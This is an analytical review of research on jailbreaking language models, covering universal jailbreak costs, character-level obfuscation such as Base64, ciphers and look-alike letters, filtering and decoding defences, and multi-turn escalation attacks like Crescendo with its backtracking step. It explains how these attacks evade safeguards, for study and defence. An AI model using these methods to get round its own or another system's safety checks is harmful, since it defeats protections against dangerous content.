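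The researchers built each test attack from one part that carries the request, a selection of parts that strengthen the attack, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. They allowed only one transform because chaining several tends to produce prompts that the model can't parse. The parts can still be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

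The researchers tested the attacks on 360 goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the goals are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half state a harmful purpose openly. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight goals per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 new goals, then ran all 72 only in the areas where the attack had passed both rounds. They call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the goals in at least one area.

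| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

An average cost is the money spent on a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and the estimate corrects for near-duplicates. This second estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Neither system has a finite figure in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four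 systems. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing systems than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber. It also says the $58 attack worked in every area tested. The technical report doesn't support that claim, since an attack needs to work in only one area to count, and neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The announcement's wording is more cautious about the two systems that withstood the attacks, and it states that the result does not certify safety.

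Unlike Sarabamoun, FAR.AI's researchers tested the plain requests as a control, sending each one ten times and counting it if the system complied at least once. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none, so the jailbreaks clearly increased compliance. To count as a success, a response had to comply, stay on the requested topic and contain enough of the expected harmful content. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

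FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Its report cites Zhu and colleagues for the claim that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve. This slightly overstates their finding, which was that the tax shrinks. Elaborate ciphers still reduce the protected models' performance by about a third.

Developers have released newer systems since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added in November 2026, the chance is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, twenty chemical weapons attempts would give an attacker about a 69% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% against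 GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts don't meet those assumptions, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracked models' chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The headline rates combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how much obfuscation contributes.

Greater capability doesn't seem to make models resistant to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that every system could still be broken, though the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits engineering effort for the gains. FAR.AI's researchers similarly link the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on layered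 defences.

### Cleaning up the characters

Unicode often has several ways of writing what people treat as the same character. Normalisation converts these variants to one form before a filter or a tokenizer processes the text. The version most useful against disguise is compatibility normalisation, known as NFKC, which turns full-width letters and the bold or script letters of mathematics into ordinary ones. It does nothing to most of the other disguises of `hello`:

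| Disguised text | After compatibility normalisation | What would recover `hello` |
|---|---|---|
| `ｈｅｌｌｏ` (full-width letters) | `hello` | Nothing more |
| `hellо` (with a Cyrillic "о") | Unchanged | A table of look-alike letters |
| `hel[ZWSP]lo` (with a zero-width space) | Unchanged | Removing invisible characters |
| `h3ll0` | Unchanged | A table of digits that stand for letters |
| `aGVsbG8=` | Unchanged | A Base64 decoder |

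Sarabamoun blames inadequate Unicode normalisation for the success of zero-width spaces (54.2%) and characters that reverse the direction of text (52.8%). Standard normalisation leaves both in place, so a developer who only added standard normalisation would still have the problem. Developers need a separate step that removes or flags these characters.

These normalisation steps take little compute and work the same way on harmless and forbidden requests. The filter and the main model also have to normalise text in the same way. Otherwise, an attacker can look for strings that seem harmless after the filter's normalisation but are readable after the model's.

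### Decoding before classification

A defender can decode text in common encodings and pass the result to the classifier along with the original. *DecipherGuard* combines this step with further training of the classifier. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends that filters understand common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, as well as structured data and text inside images.

A decoder can't easily tell which text is encoded. Base64 has a recognisable alphabet, but many ordinary words are also valid Base64. The word `test`, for example, decodes to three meaningless bytes. A decoder therefore has to check whether the output looks like language before it treats the input as disguised text. ROT13 text has no marker, so the simplest way to detect it is to apply ROT13 and see whether English comes out. A Caesar cipher with an unknown shift requires trying up to 25 possibilities. Each additional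 transform the decoder checks for adds work, and checking for combinations multiplies it.

A fixed set of decoders can't cover a cipher that an attacker invents and explains in the prompt. To catch such a cipher, the defender needs a classifier that can follow the explanation about as well as the main model can.

### Counting characters per token

A filter can also recognise disguised text without decoding it. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but build unfamiliar strings from short pieces, so disguised text tends to have fewer characters per token. The filter in *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) flags a text if its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold.

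Their example is a 613-character passage of English prose. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns it into 128 tokens, an average of about 4.79 characters per token. A Caesar cipher with a shift of three keeps the character count the same but raises the token count to 294, so the average falls to about 2.09. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the plain version and flags the enciphered one. The filter needs no key or second language model, and the service has to tokenize the text anyway.

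Zychlinski and Kainan tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: binary, Base64, Caesar cipher, reversed text and `h3ll0`-style spelling. They claim 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy for all five together, depending on the tokenizer, and report that the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. They also found that it separated the original prompts from the disguised ones more clearly than perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

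Those are the inventors' own figures, and they chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The test didn't include look-alike letters from other alphabets or invisible characters. A fair test would set the threshold in advance and apply it to new text, including kinds the inventors hadn't thought of.

An average over the whole message can also hide a short disguised part. If someone adds a 20-character Base64 string to the plain passage and the tokenizer needs 12 tokens for it, the average is 633 characters ÷ 140 tokens, or 4.52, still well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose a sliding window, which applies the test to a few tokens at a time. This requires many more tests per message, and each could mistakenly flag an unusual name or a web link.

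Chinese and Arabic cause a different problem, because ordinary text in these languages also has few characters per token. The proposed remedy uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model built mainly for English. It splits the three characters 你好吗 ("how are you?") into fragments, producing six tokens. Decoded separately, the fragments produce more characters than the original text, which doesn't happen with ordinary English. The filter can use this difference to tell the languages apart and avoid treating plain Chinese as a cipher. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic.

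### Screening answers and whole exchanges

Filtering the output is often easier than filtering the input, because the model may answer in plain English. Some attackers therefore ask the model to disguise its answer too, as in 6 of the 19 cipher jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected. This makes the task harder for the model. Guo, Sleight and Roger, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately.

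Anthropic's classifier screens the request and the answer together, so it can use a plain answer to interpret a disguised request. The low evasion rates for most of the 28 jailbreaks are the best available evidence that a deployed classifier can stop obfuscated attacks, but they don't show which part of the exchange led the classifier to detect each attack.

*AI Security Leaderboard* gives some idea of how much developers rely on screening before the model answers, because it reports how many plain requests were rejected at that stage. Claude Fable 5's provider rejected all of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was at least 80% in biology and cyber but no more than 20% in the other areas. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more than 80% of the plain biology requests this way but few or none of the others, apart from 39% of the chemistry requests to Grok. Biology is also where random search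 found no universal jailbreak against either of them. This pattern is consistent with an outer filter helping, but it rests on plain requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the jailbreaks in the areas where few plain requests were blocked before the model answered.

FAR.AI's researchers recommend that defenders also monitor the model's written reasoning, which may be in plain language even if the answer isn't. They also suggest classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. These classifiers use the model's interpretation of the request, so changing the request's characters may mislead them less. The researchers say such monitors are often harder to bypass than text filters, though they need careful calibration and outside testers usually can't examine them. The researchers also want filters to consider the conversation's history, since an attacker can spread a harmful purpose over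 several messages.

### Training the model to refuse disguised requests

If refusals fail because safety training left out encoded text, the obvious remedy is to include it. A developer can run existing training examples through a set of transforms and teach the model to refuse the harmful ones while still answering the harmless ones. Unlike a filter, this relies on the main model's ability to decode, so the safeguard could improve as the model gets better at decoding.

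The studies give only indirect evidence that training on disguised examples works. Sarabamoun suggests that better safety measures explain the low attack success rates for GPT-OSS, but he lists several possible measures, including normalisation and input validation, and couldn't separate their effects. The leading systems combine so many defences that their results don't isolate the effect of training either. A direct test would train one copy of a model with disguised examples and another without them, then test both on transforms that neither had seen. Using unseen transforms matters most, because a model that has learned to refuse Base64 requests may not have learned to refuse requests disguised in other ways.

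### Legitimate text that looks disguised

All of these defences can interfere with ordinary users. Programmers paste Base64 into chatbots because email attachments, images and configuration files contain it. They also use hexadecimal strings to identify software versions and check whether files have changed. Security analysts ask for help decoding suspicious scripts, which a filter for disguised text would flag. The English prompts in Zychlinski and Kainan's test are little help in estimating how often their filter would block these users.

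Mixed scripts and invisible characters have normal uses too. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji use a similar one to combine symbols into one picture. Compatibility normalisation turns x² into x2, which changes a formula's meaning. Replacing every Cyrillic "о" with a Latin one would damage Russian text. A safer rule is to flag words that mix two alphabets, but product names and technical writing sometimes do that legitimately.

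Even a low false-positive rate matters because most users are not attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 hides a forbidden request, and that a filter catches all of these but wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. In a million prompts, it flags 100 attacks and about 2,000 harmless messages, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. Blocking every flagged message would annoy many users. It makes more sense to decode the flagged text or send it to a classifier that uses more compute.

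FAR.AI's leaderboard contains only harmful goals, so a system could score well on it and still refuse far too many harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index in December 2026 that scores systems on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A developer who reports that a new filter stops encoded attacks should also report how the filter handles encoded homework and log files.

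### Obfuscation alone and in combination

None of the three main studies cleanly measures how much obfuscation adds to an attack's success. Sarabamoun's comes closest because his attacks consist mainly of changed characters, but it has no plain-text control, so we can't tell how many of the attacks would have succeeded without obfuscation.

Encoding is the only listed mechanism in 6 of the 19 cipher jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. The other 13 add a persona, injected instructions, a disguised answer or some mixture of these. One of the six also puts the encoded text inside a puzzle for the model to solve. The paper reports no results for the same ciphers without these additions, so when an elaborate cipher evades the classifier, the cipher may be responsible for all or only part of the evasion. The cause of the performance loss is also uncertain, because a long set of instructions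 can distract a model just as a cipher can.

Every attack in *AI Security Leaderboard* includes a part that carries the request, so no result concerns an encoding used alone. The parts of the random attacks vary independently, so the researchers could estimate the average effect of each part, including each transform, by subtracting the success rate of attacks without it from the rate of attacks with it. They found that the parts the expert left out had little or no benefit and sometimes made attacks worse. To avoid helping attackers, they published the individual results under labels such as "Primitive 9", so readers can't tell which ones are encodings. The 17 transforms also include conversions to other media, which aren't character-level obfuscation.

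Names wouldn't settle the matter entirely, because the calculation averages over every combination that includes a given part. An encoding that adds ten points to half of the strategies and subtracts ten from the other half would appear to have no effect.

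## How obfuscation differs from multi-turn attacks

An encoded request contains its whole meaning in one message, but in a form that a safeguard may be unable to read. In a multi-turn attack, every message can be ordinary English, and the harmful request develops over the conversation. These methods exploit different weaknesses, so a model that resists encoded requests may still fail against a multi-turn attack. An attacker can also combine the two by encoding a message within a multi-turn attack.

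### How an escalating conversation works

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack. The attacker opens with a harmless question about the general subject. Each later message builds on the model's last answer and asks for a little more, so it never moves far from what the model has already discussed. The attacker says little or nothing about the real objective, and most of the sensitive wording in the conversation comes from the model.

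The inventors think the attack works because models tend to continue patterns and pay close attention to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

If the model refuses a question, the attacker deletes the question and the refusal, then continues from the previous answer with a reworded version. Researchers call this backtracking. The refusal is no longer in the model's input, so it can't make the model more cautious later.

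Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack. A second language model writes each question using the target's latest answer, a summary of the earlier answers and a score for how close the task is to completion. Another model checks for refusals. They allowed ten rounds per conversation and ten conversations per task, or up to 100 messages per task. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a smaller version that has eight turns and at most two backtracks, and stops once the score reaches 0.8 out of 1.

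Russinovich and colleagues tested how much the earlier turns matter with a mild example, getting Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal.

| Messages sent, in order | Chance of a compliant opening to the last reply |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
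| History of the word, request for a paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, request for a paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| The same three messages, but the last one names the word | under 1% |

In the last two rows, the attacker requests the same paragraph after the same conversation, but writes "it" in one and the word itself in the other. Like ROT13, the pronoun keeps the word out of the final message, so a filter that reads one message at a time finds nothing. But anyone can decode ROT13 from the message alone, while a reader needs the earlier conversation to know what "it" refers to.

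The researchers also restored the model's previous answer one sentence at a time. Compliance generally became more likely as they restored more of it, and still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text. These results illustrate the mechanism well, but they don't establish how strong the effect is in general, because they cover one request and one old model, and a reply that opens with "Sure" hasn't yet completed the task.

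### Six points of comparison

| | Character-level obfuscation | Multi-turn escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the harmful meaning? | Complete in one message, but disguised | Spread over the conversation, and often partly in the model's own answers |
| Do earlier turns matter? | No | Yes |
| Does the method use the target's replies? | No, the rule is fixed in advance | Usually, to choose the next message and recover from refusals |
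| What does one attempt cost? | One message and a trivial computation | Several messages, plus an attacking model and judges, or several minutes of a person's time |
| Which defence can detect it? | A decoder, or a classifier able to read the disguise | A monitor that reads the whole conversation |
| What does a fix look like? | Normalise or decode text before screening, and train refusals on disguised requests | Assess the conversation as a whole, and train refusals on long conversations |

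Some multi-turn attacks send a fixed list of messages regardless of how the model responds, so they are exceptions to the third row but not to the rest of the table.

Obfuscation and multi-turn attacks mostly need different defences. A decoder doesn't help against Crescendo, because its prompts aren't encoded. A monitor that detects gradual escalation in a conversation can still miss a Base64 string if it can't decode Base64. Output filters are the main defence that works against both, as long as the model answers in plain language. In the manual tests by Russinovich and colleagues, Crescendo succeeded against the model behind Google's Gemini service on all ten tasks, but a filter then blocked the answer on two of them.

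*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that models which don't retain the conversation are more resistant to Crescendo. This supports the idea that the attack relies on earlier turns, but removing that history isn't a practical fix for a chatbot, since users expect it to remember what they said.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, sorts defences by how much they can observe: a single turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions. A defence that can read an encoding needs only one message to detect it. Harmful intent that builds gradually may become apparent only over the session, and an attacker who divides the work between separate sessions can hide it even from a monitor that reads each session in full.

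Reading more of the conversation doesn't help a monitor that can't interpret it. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested guardrails against requests that used a word-substitution cipher spread over several messages. The table shows the share of attacks that the guardrails failed to block.

| Guardrail | Reads each message alone | Reads the whole conversation |
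|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| The researchers' own judge, using GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| Either guardrail, using GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |

With the weaker model, both guardrails did worse when they had the whole conversation. NeMo with GPT-4 got a perfect score, but it also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless enciphered conversations, so it was blocking nearly everything. The researchers' judge was much more useful because it flagged only 2.1% of them, though it also flagged 35.7% of harmless requests that contained alarming words.

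Oddly, the same GPT-4 judge missed 14.1% of the attacks when they were sent as a single message. This is probably because a conversation counted as blocked if the guardrail flagged any of its messages, so each extra message gave the guardrail another chance to catch the attack. The attack also had to spell out the harmful words when it explained the cipher, and the multi-turn version put those words in separate, short messages.

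### What human attackers and automated ones achieved

Until 2024, developers mostly tested new defences with automated single-turn attacks, and several defences looked nearly unbreakable. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these defences against experienced human red-teamers. The red-teamers tried to get protected versions of a small Llama 3 model to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. Up to three people could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the claimed successes.

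| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best single automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The successful conversations, together with some from a separate biosecurity test, became a public dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 jailbreaks, or about 5.4 prompts each. According to the paper's summary, people exceeded 70% success against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but the human rate against RR was only 51.7%, and automated attacks already did quite well against DERTA. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, so the setup may have differed.

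The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure the effect of using several turns. The human red-teamers could also think about why an attempt had failed and change tactics, or hand the request to a colleague. About 92% of their successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try the same requests in a single message. The figure therefore reflects how they preferred to work and doesn't show how many of those requests needed a conversation. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks and note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more. A successful human attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

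*X-Teaming* (2025) replaced the people with several cooperating language models, which plan a set of strategies, carry them out over several turns and revise prompts that fail. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran it for five turns on 159 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 80.5% of them against Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. Against current models, the rate was 46.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 15.1% for Muse Glimmer and 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

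So some developers have made this kind of attack much harder, though testing only five turns makes the defences look stronger than they are. When the researchers continued the failed conversations for another five turns, the success rate rose to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 54.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### The same request in one message or several

A fair test of how the number of turns affects an attack has to keep the request the same. That is hard with Crescendo, because its messages depend on the model's answers. Gibbs and colleagues solved the problem by writing attacks that they could send in one message or split across several.

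The researchers replaced the revealing words of each request with innocent ones and gave the model a list for reversing the substitution. In their harmless example, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse". The single-turn version puts the list and the disguised instruction in one message. The multi-turn version sends the same text in pieces, with the instruction last. In some prompts, they also told the model to write its answer in a Caesar cipher. They tested eight models from 2024 and labelled 382 cases by hand.

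| Cases counted | Success in one message | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| Model understood the request | 28.7% | 36.1% |
| Understood, answer in plain English | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Understood, answer in a Caesar cipher | 38.6% | 54.1% |

Dividing the message changed the success rate by only about three points overall. The gap was wider among requests that the models understood, but six of the eight models understood fewer requests in the multi-turn form. Splitting the text therefore seems to have made models less able to decode it but also somewhat less likely to refuse it. Heavier ciphers have the same trade-off, as does the Caesar cipher, which raised success considerably when the model understood the request but made almost no difference across all cases.

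Gibbs and colleagues focus more on requests that succeeded in only one form. Of the requests that worked against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as several messages and 8.3% only as one. Against GPT-3.5, more requests worked only as one message than only as several, and the one-message group made up a third of the successful requests. They conclude that testers need to try both forms.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because each prompt was run only once. If every request had an independent 25% chance of success in each form, about 86% of the requests that succeeded at all would succeed in only one form, by luck. The lopsided result for Opus is better evidence than the mismatch itself, but those percentages could come from as few as twelve successful requests, with five working only as several messages and one only as a single message.

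The experiment also leaves out most of what makes Crescendo work, because the messages don't escalate or adapt to the model's replies. A small effect here doesn't rule out a large effect from a conversation that adapts. The input cipher replaces whole words, so it falls outside character-level obfuscation, and only the enciphered answers involve a change of letters.

### How much of the advantage comes from extra attempts

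An adaptive conversation gives the attacker many attempts, and a single-turn attack given the same number of attempts might do equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repeated attempts alone can raise an attack's success rate.

Russinovich and colleagues reported that Crescendo succeeded on 98% of 50 tasks against GPT-4, but this counts a task as a success if any of its ten conversations worked. Crescendo's average success rate was 56.2%. The best rival method averaged 40.0%, or 76% when one success was enough. The paper describes Crescendo's average advantage on GPT-4 as 29% to 61%, calculated by dividing the gaps by Crescendo's own rate. The gaps themselves are 16 to 34 percentage points.

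Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. They first gave each attack its inventors' settings, with up to 50 messages. Then they limited every attack to ten messages and ruled out restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different automated judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5 on 159 HarmBench requests:

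| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten messages, original judge | Original settings, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

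Crescendo ranks last under the original conditions and second under the strict ones. Its success rate hardly depends on the number of messages, while X-Teaming and Chain of Attack lose close to half of theirs. Nearly all of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success came from a lenient judge. Published success rates for multi-turn attacks therefore don't reliably show how well the conversations themselves work.

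Zhang and colleagues didn't run a single-turn attack with the same allowance, so they can't settle whether a conversation works better than repeated single-turn attempts. Results from other comparisons are mixed. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks did better than single-turn ones on the same harmful goals with one attempt each, but a different program wrote the single-turn prompts. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which concerns one AI agent attacking another, the highest success rate was 73.1% for single-turn attacks with a larger text allowance and 77.4% for attacks of up to three turns. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found in controlled tests that deliberately organising a conversation mattered more than adding length or queries.

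The results suggest that extra attempts explain much of the difference between published multi-turn attacks, and that message order has a separate effect in at least some cases. Giving a single figure for how much repetition contributes would be overconfident.

Not every message in a successful multi-turn attack is necessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson removed the attacker's earliest messages from successful attacks and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote new answers. In 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the last 51% of the messages were enough on average to reach about the same score. For two-turn attacks, the published averages imply that the final message alone was enough in about 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail, another automated attack.

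The researchers counted the shortest version that worked, and a short version could succeed by chance, so the 51% is probably a little low and the 54% and 64% a little high. The omitted messages may also have helped the attacker find the later ones. Even so, an attack that took a conversation to discover can work as a single message.

### Two questions and four combinations

Obfuscation concerns how the text is written, and "multi-turn" concerns how the exchange is organised. An answer to either question leaves the other open, as a case in each cell of this grid shows:

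| | One message | Several messages, with earlier ones affecting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | A forbidden request inside a role-play | Crescendo |
| Disguised characters | A forbidden request in Base64 | A conversation in which a request appears in look-alike letters |

The bottom-right case comes from the human red-teaming by Li and colleagues. One of their published conversations includes a prompt written in Unicode characters that resemble ordinary letters. A red-teamer who worked on CYGNET also reported that a "stylized input" combined well with other tactics. The dataset can't show how common such combinations were, because the red-teamers labeled each jailbreak with one main tactic. The "obfuscation" label is also broad, and includes using synonyms and surrounding the request with harmless questions.

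A tester could harmlessly combine the two techniques by asking a model about greetings, then about the short messages programmers use to test software, and finally sending `SGVsbG8sIHdvcmxkIQ==` and asking for a reply in the same style. The conversation prepares the model for the last message, and the encoding hides that message from a filter. Some red-teaming tools can pair a conversational strategy with an encoding this way.

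*SEMA*, a paper about training a model to carry out multi-turn attacks, calls single-turn attacks "merely a special case" of multi-turn ones. That works for the columns of the grid, since one message is the shortest possible exchange, but it doesn't affect the rows, because an exchange of any length can use plain or encoded text.

The two properties may still affect each other. Crescendo relies on the model's earlier answers, and a model that has to write them in a cipher may lose track of the conversation. An encoded message after several plain ones might also trigger a filter that had passed the earlier ones. But a conversation also lets the attacker supply examples, which helped models decode unfamiliar ciphers in the tests by Maskey and colleagues. Measuring these effects requires separate runs with and without each technique.

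### Cases that are hard to place

An attacker may teach the model a cipher over several turns. Suppose the first messages explain that `k` stands for "h", `h` for "e", `o` for "l" and `r` for "o", and the last message is `khoor`. The earlier turns matter because they contain the key, and the last message is disguised at the character level. The attack therefore belongs in the bottom-right cell, even though the turns don't escalate. The multi-turn prompts that Gibbs and colleagues used have the same structure, except that their key consists of words.

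An attacker can split a request across messages with or without obfuscating it. If one message ends in `hel` and the next begins with `lo`, a monitor can recover the word by joining the messages, without decoding anything. Only the split hides the word, so the attack is multi-turn but not obfuscated. If the attacker also encodes each piece in Base64, the attack is both. An attacker can instead divide the objective into several complete, innocent-looking questions, which leaves no hidden string to recover.

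An attacker may ask related questions in separate sessions and combine the answers afterwards. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call this session-splitting and class it as a multi-turn attack. The name "multi-turn" fits it badly, since each session might contain only one question and the model never receives the earlier exchanges. Session-splitting is better treated as a third way of organising an attack, because a monitor has to link the sessions to detect it.

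Many-shot jailbreaking is a single-turn attack by the definition used here, although its prompt looks like a long conversation. The attacker fills one prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, then adds a real request. The target wrote none of the answers, and the attacker couldn't adapt to them. Russinovich and colleagues describe prompts with more than 100 such examples. In their own test, 128 examples and the task came to about 33,000 tokens. The prompt is readable unless the attacker also disguises the characters.

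In an ordinary chat window, an attacker can only put invented exchanges in the user's message. Some programming interfaces also let the user edit the assistant's earlier replies, so the model may receive an invented history in the same form as a real one. The attack is still single-turn because the attacker makes only one request to the target, but a tester should note that it required an interface that allows such edits.

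Multi-turn jailbreaks can also be rewritten as single messages. In *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues do this with structured prompts, for instance by arranging the attacker's messages as a numbered list. They aim to keep much of the conversation's effectiveness while sending only one message. The original attack is multi-turn and the rewritten one is single-turn, so a tester who finds a weakness through a long conversation and then reproduces it with one message has two different results to report. Another attacker could reuse the single message more easily.

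## How existing taxonomies and tools classify obfuscation

Some published schemes classify Base64 as a kind of attack, some as a setting that a tester adds to an attack, and a few as both. Much of this difference comes from how the schemes are used. Auditors who count attacks want each one to belong to a single category, while testers who build attacks want components they can combine.

To compare the schemes, suppose a user sends a chatbot `SGVsbG8sIHdvcmxkIQ==`, the Base64 form of "Hello, world!", and asks it to decode the string and respond. The greeting stands in for a request the chatbot should refuse. A second version, with the same string as the last message of a Crescendo conversation, shows how each scheme treats combinations of techniques.

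### One place for each attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, uses a taxonomy to choose and label its test attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues published it in February 2026 in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, as part of a release called Jailbreak 0.7. They wanted outside auditors to be able to check which kinds of attack a benchmark covers, and they wanted results to stay comparable over time, since a change in the test attacks alone can make a model look more robust than last year's. So they require two people who classify the same prompt to reach the same answer, and every prompt to belong to exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or leaves.

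The taxonomy sorts single-message attacks into four families by how the text manipulates the model, regardless of the harm the attacker intends. Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding Abuse hides the request in an encoding or a format. Overt Carriers manipulate the model openly, for example through role-play or an order to ignore its rules. Composition & Ordering relies on how the pieces of a prompt are arranged.

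The taxonomy splits character-level obfuscation between two of its four families. Encoding Abuse includes the Base64 greeting and text with zero-width characters, while Perturbation includes `h3ll0` and look-alike letters. Encoding Abuse also includes readable requests wrapped in JSON, a structured data format. The taxonomy separates these wrappers from encodings at the next level down. A success rate for Encoding Abuse as a whole would mix text that a simple filter can't read with text that it can.

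Maple, Tapwal and colleagues drafted the families from existing knowledge, then tried to sort real attacks into them, drawing the attacks from research from 2015 to 2025 and from practitioners' collections. When an attack fit two categories or none, they first sharpened the definitions, and they split or merged categories only if that failed. They stopped once every collected attack fit exactly one category and every leaf category had a real example.

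The taxonomy classifies a prompt that wraps a Base64 request in role-play by whichever technique dominates. If neither clearly does, the taxonomy has no category for the prompt, because the researchers left such combinations to a later version. This rule makes consistent labeling easier, partly because it excludes the attacks that are hardest to label. It matters a good deal for obfuscation because most of the cipher jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested included another listed mechanism, so a labeler would have to decide in each case whether the cipher dominated.

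Maple, Tapwal and colleagues' taxonomy does not cover the Crescendo conversation that ends in Base64. They excluded multi-turn attacks because the conversation's history, and an attacker who adapts to it, make labelling harder.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from the full benchmark, which keeps the taxonomy unchanged. The researchers sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Their twelve attacks include at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight middle-level categories but don't cover all seventeen leaves. The researchers keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train models to resist those particular prompts. That is a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't tell whether the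 encoding results include Base64.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the models failed to interpret the rewritten prompts or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. Both explanations are plausible for encoded text, but neither would show that a model's safety training works well on encoded requests it understands.

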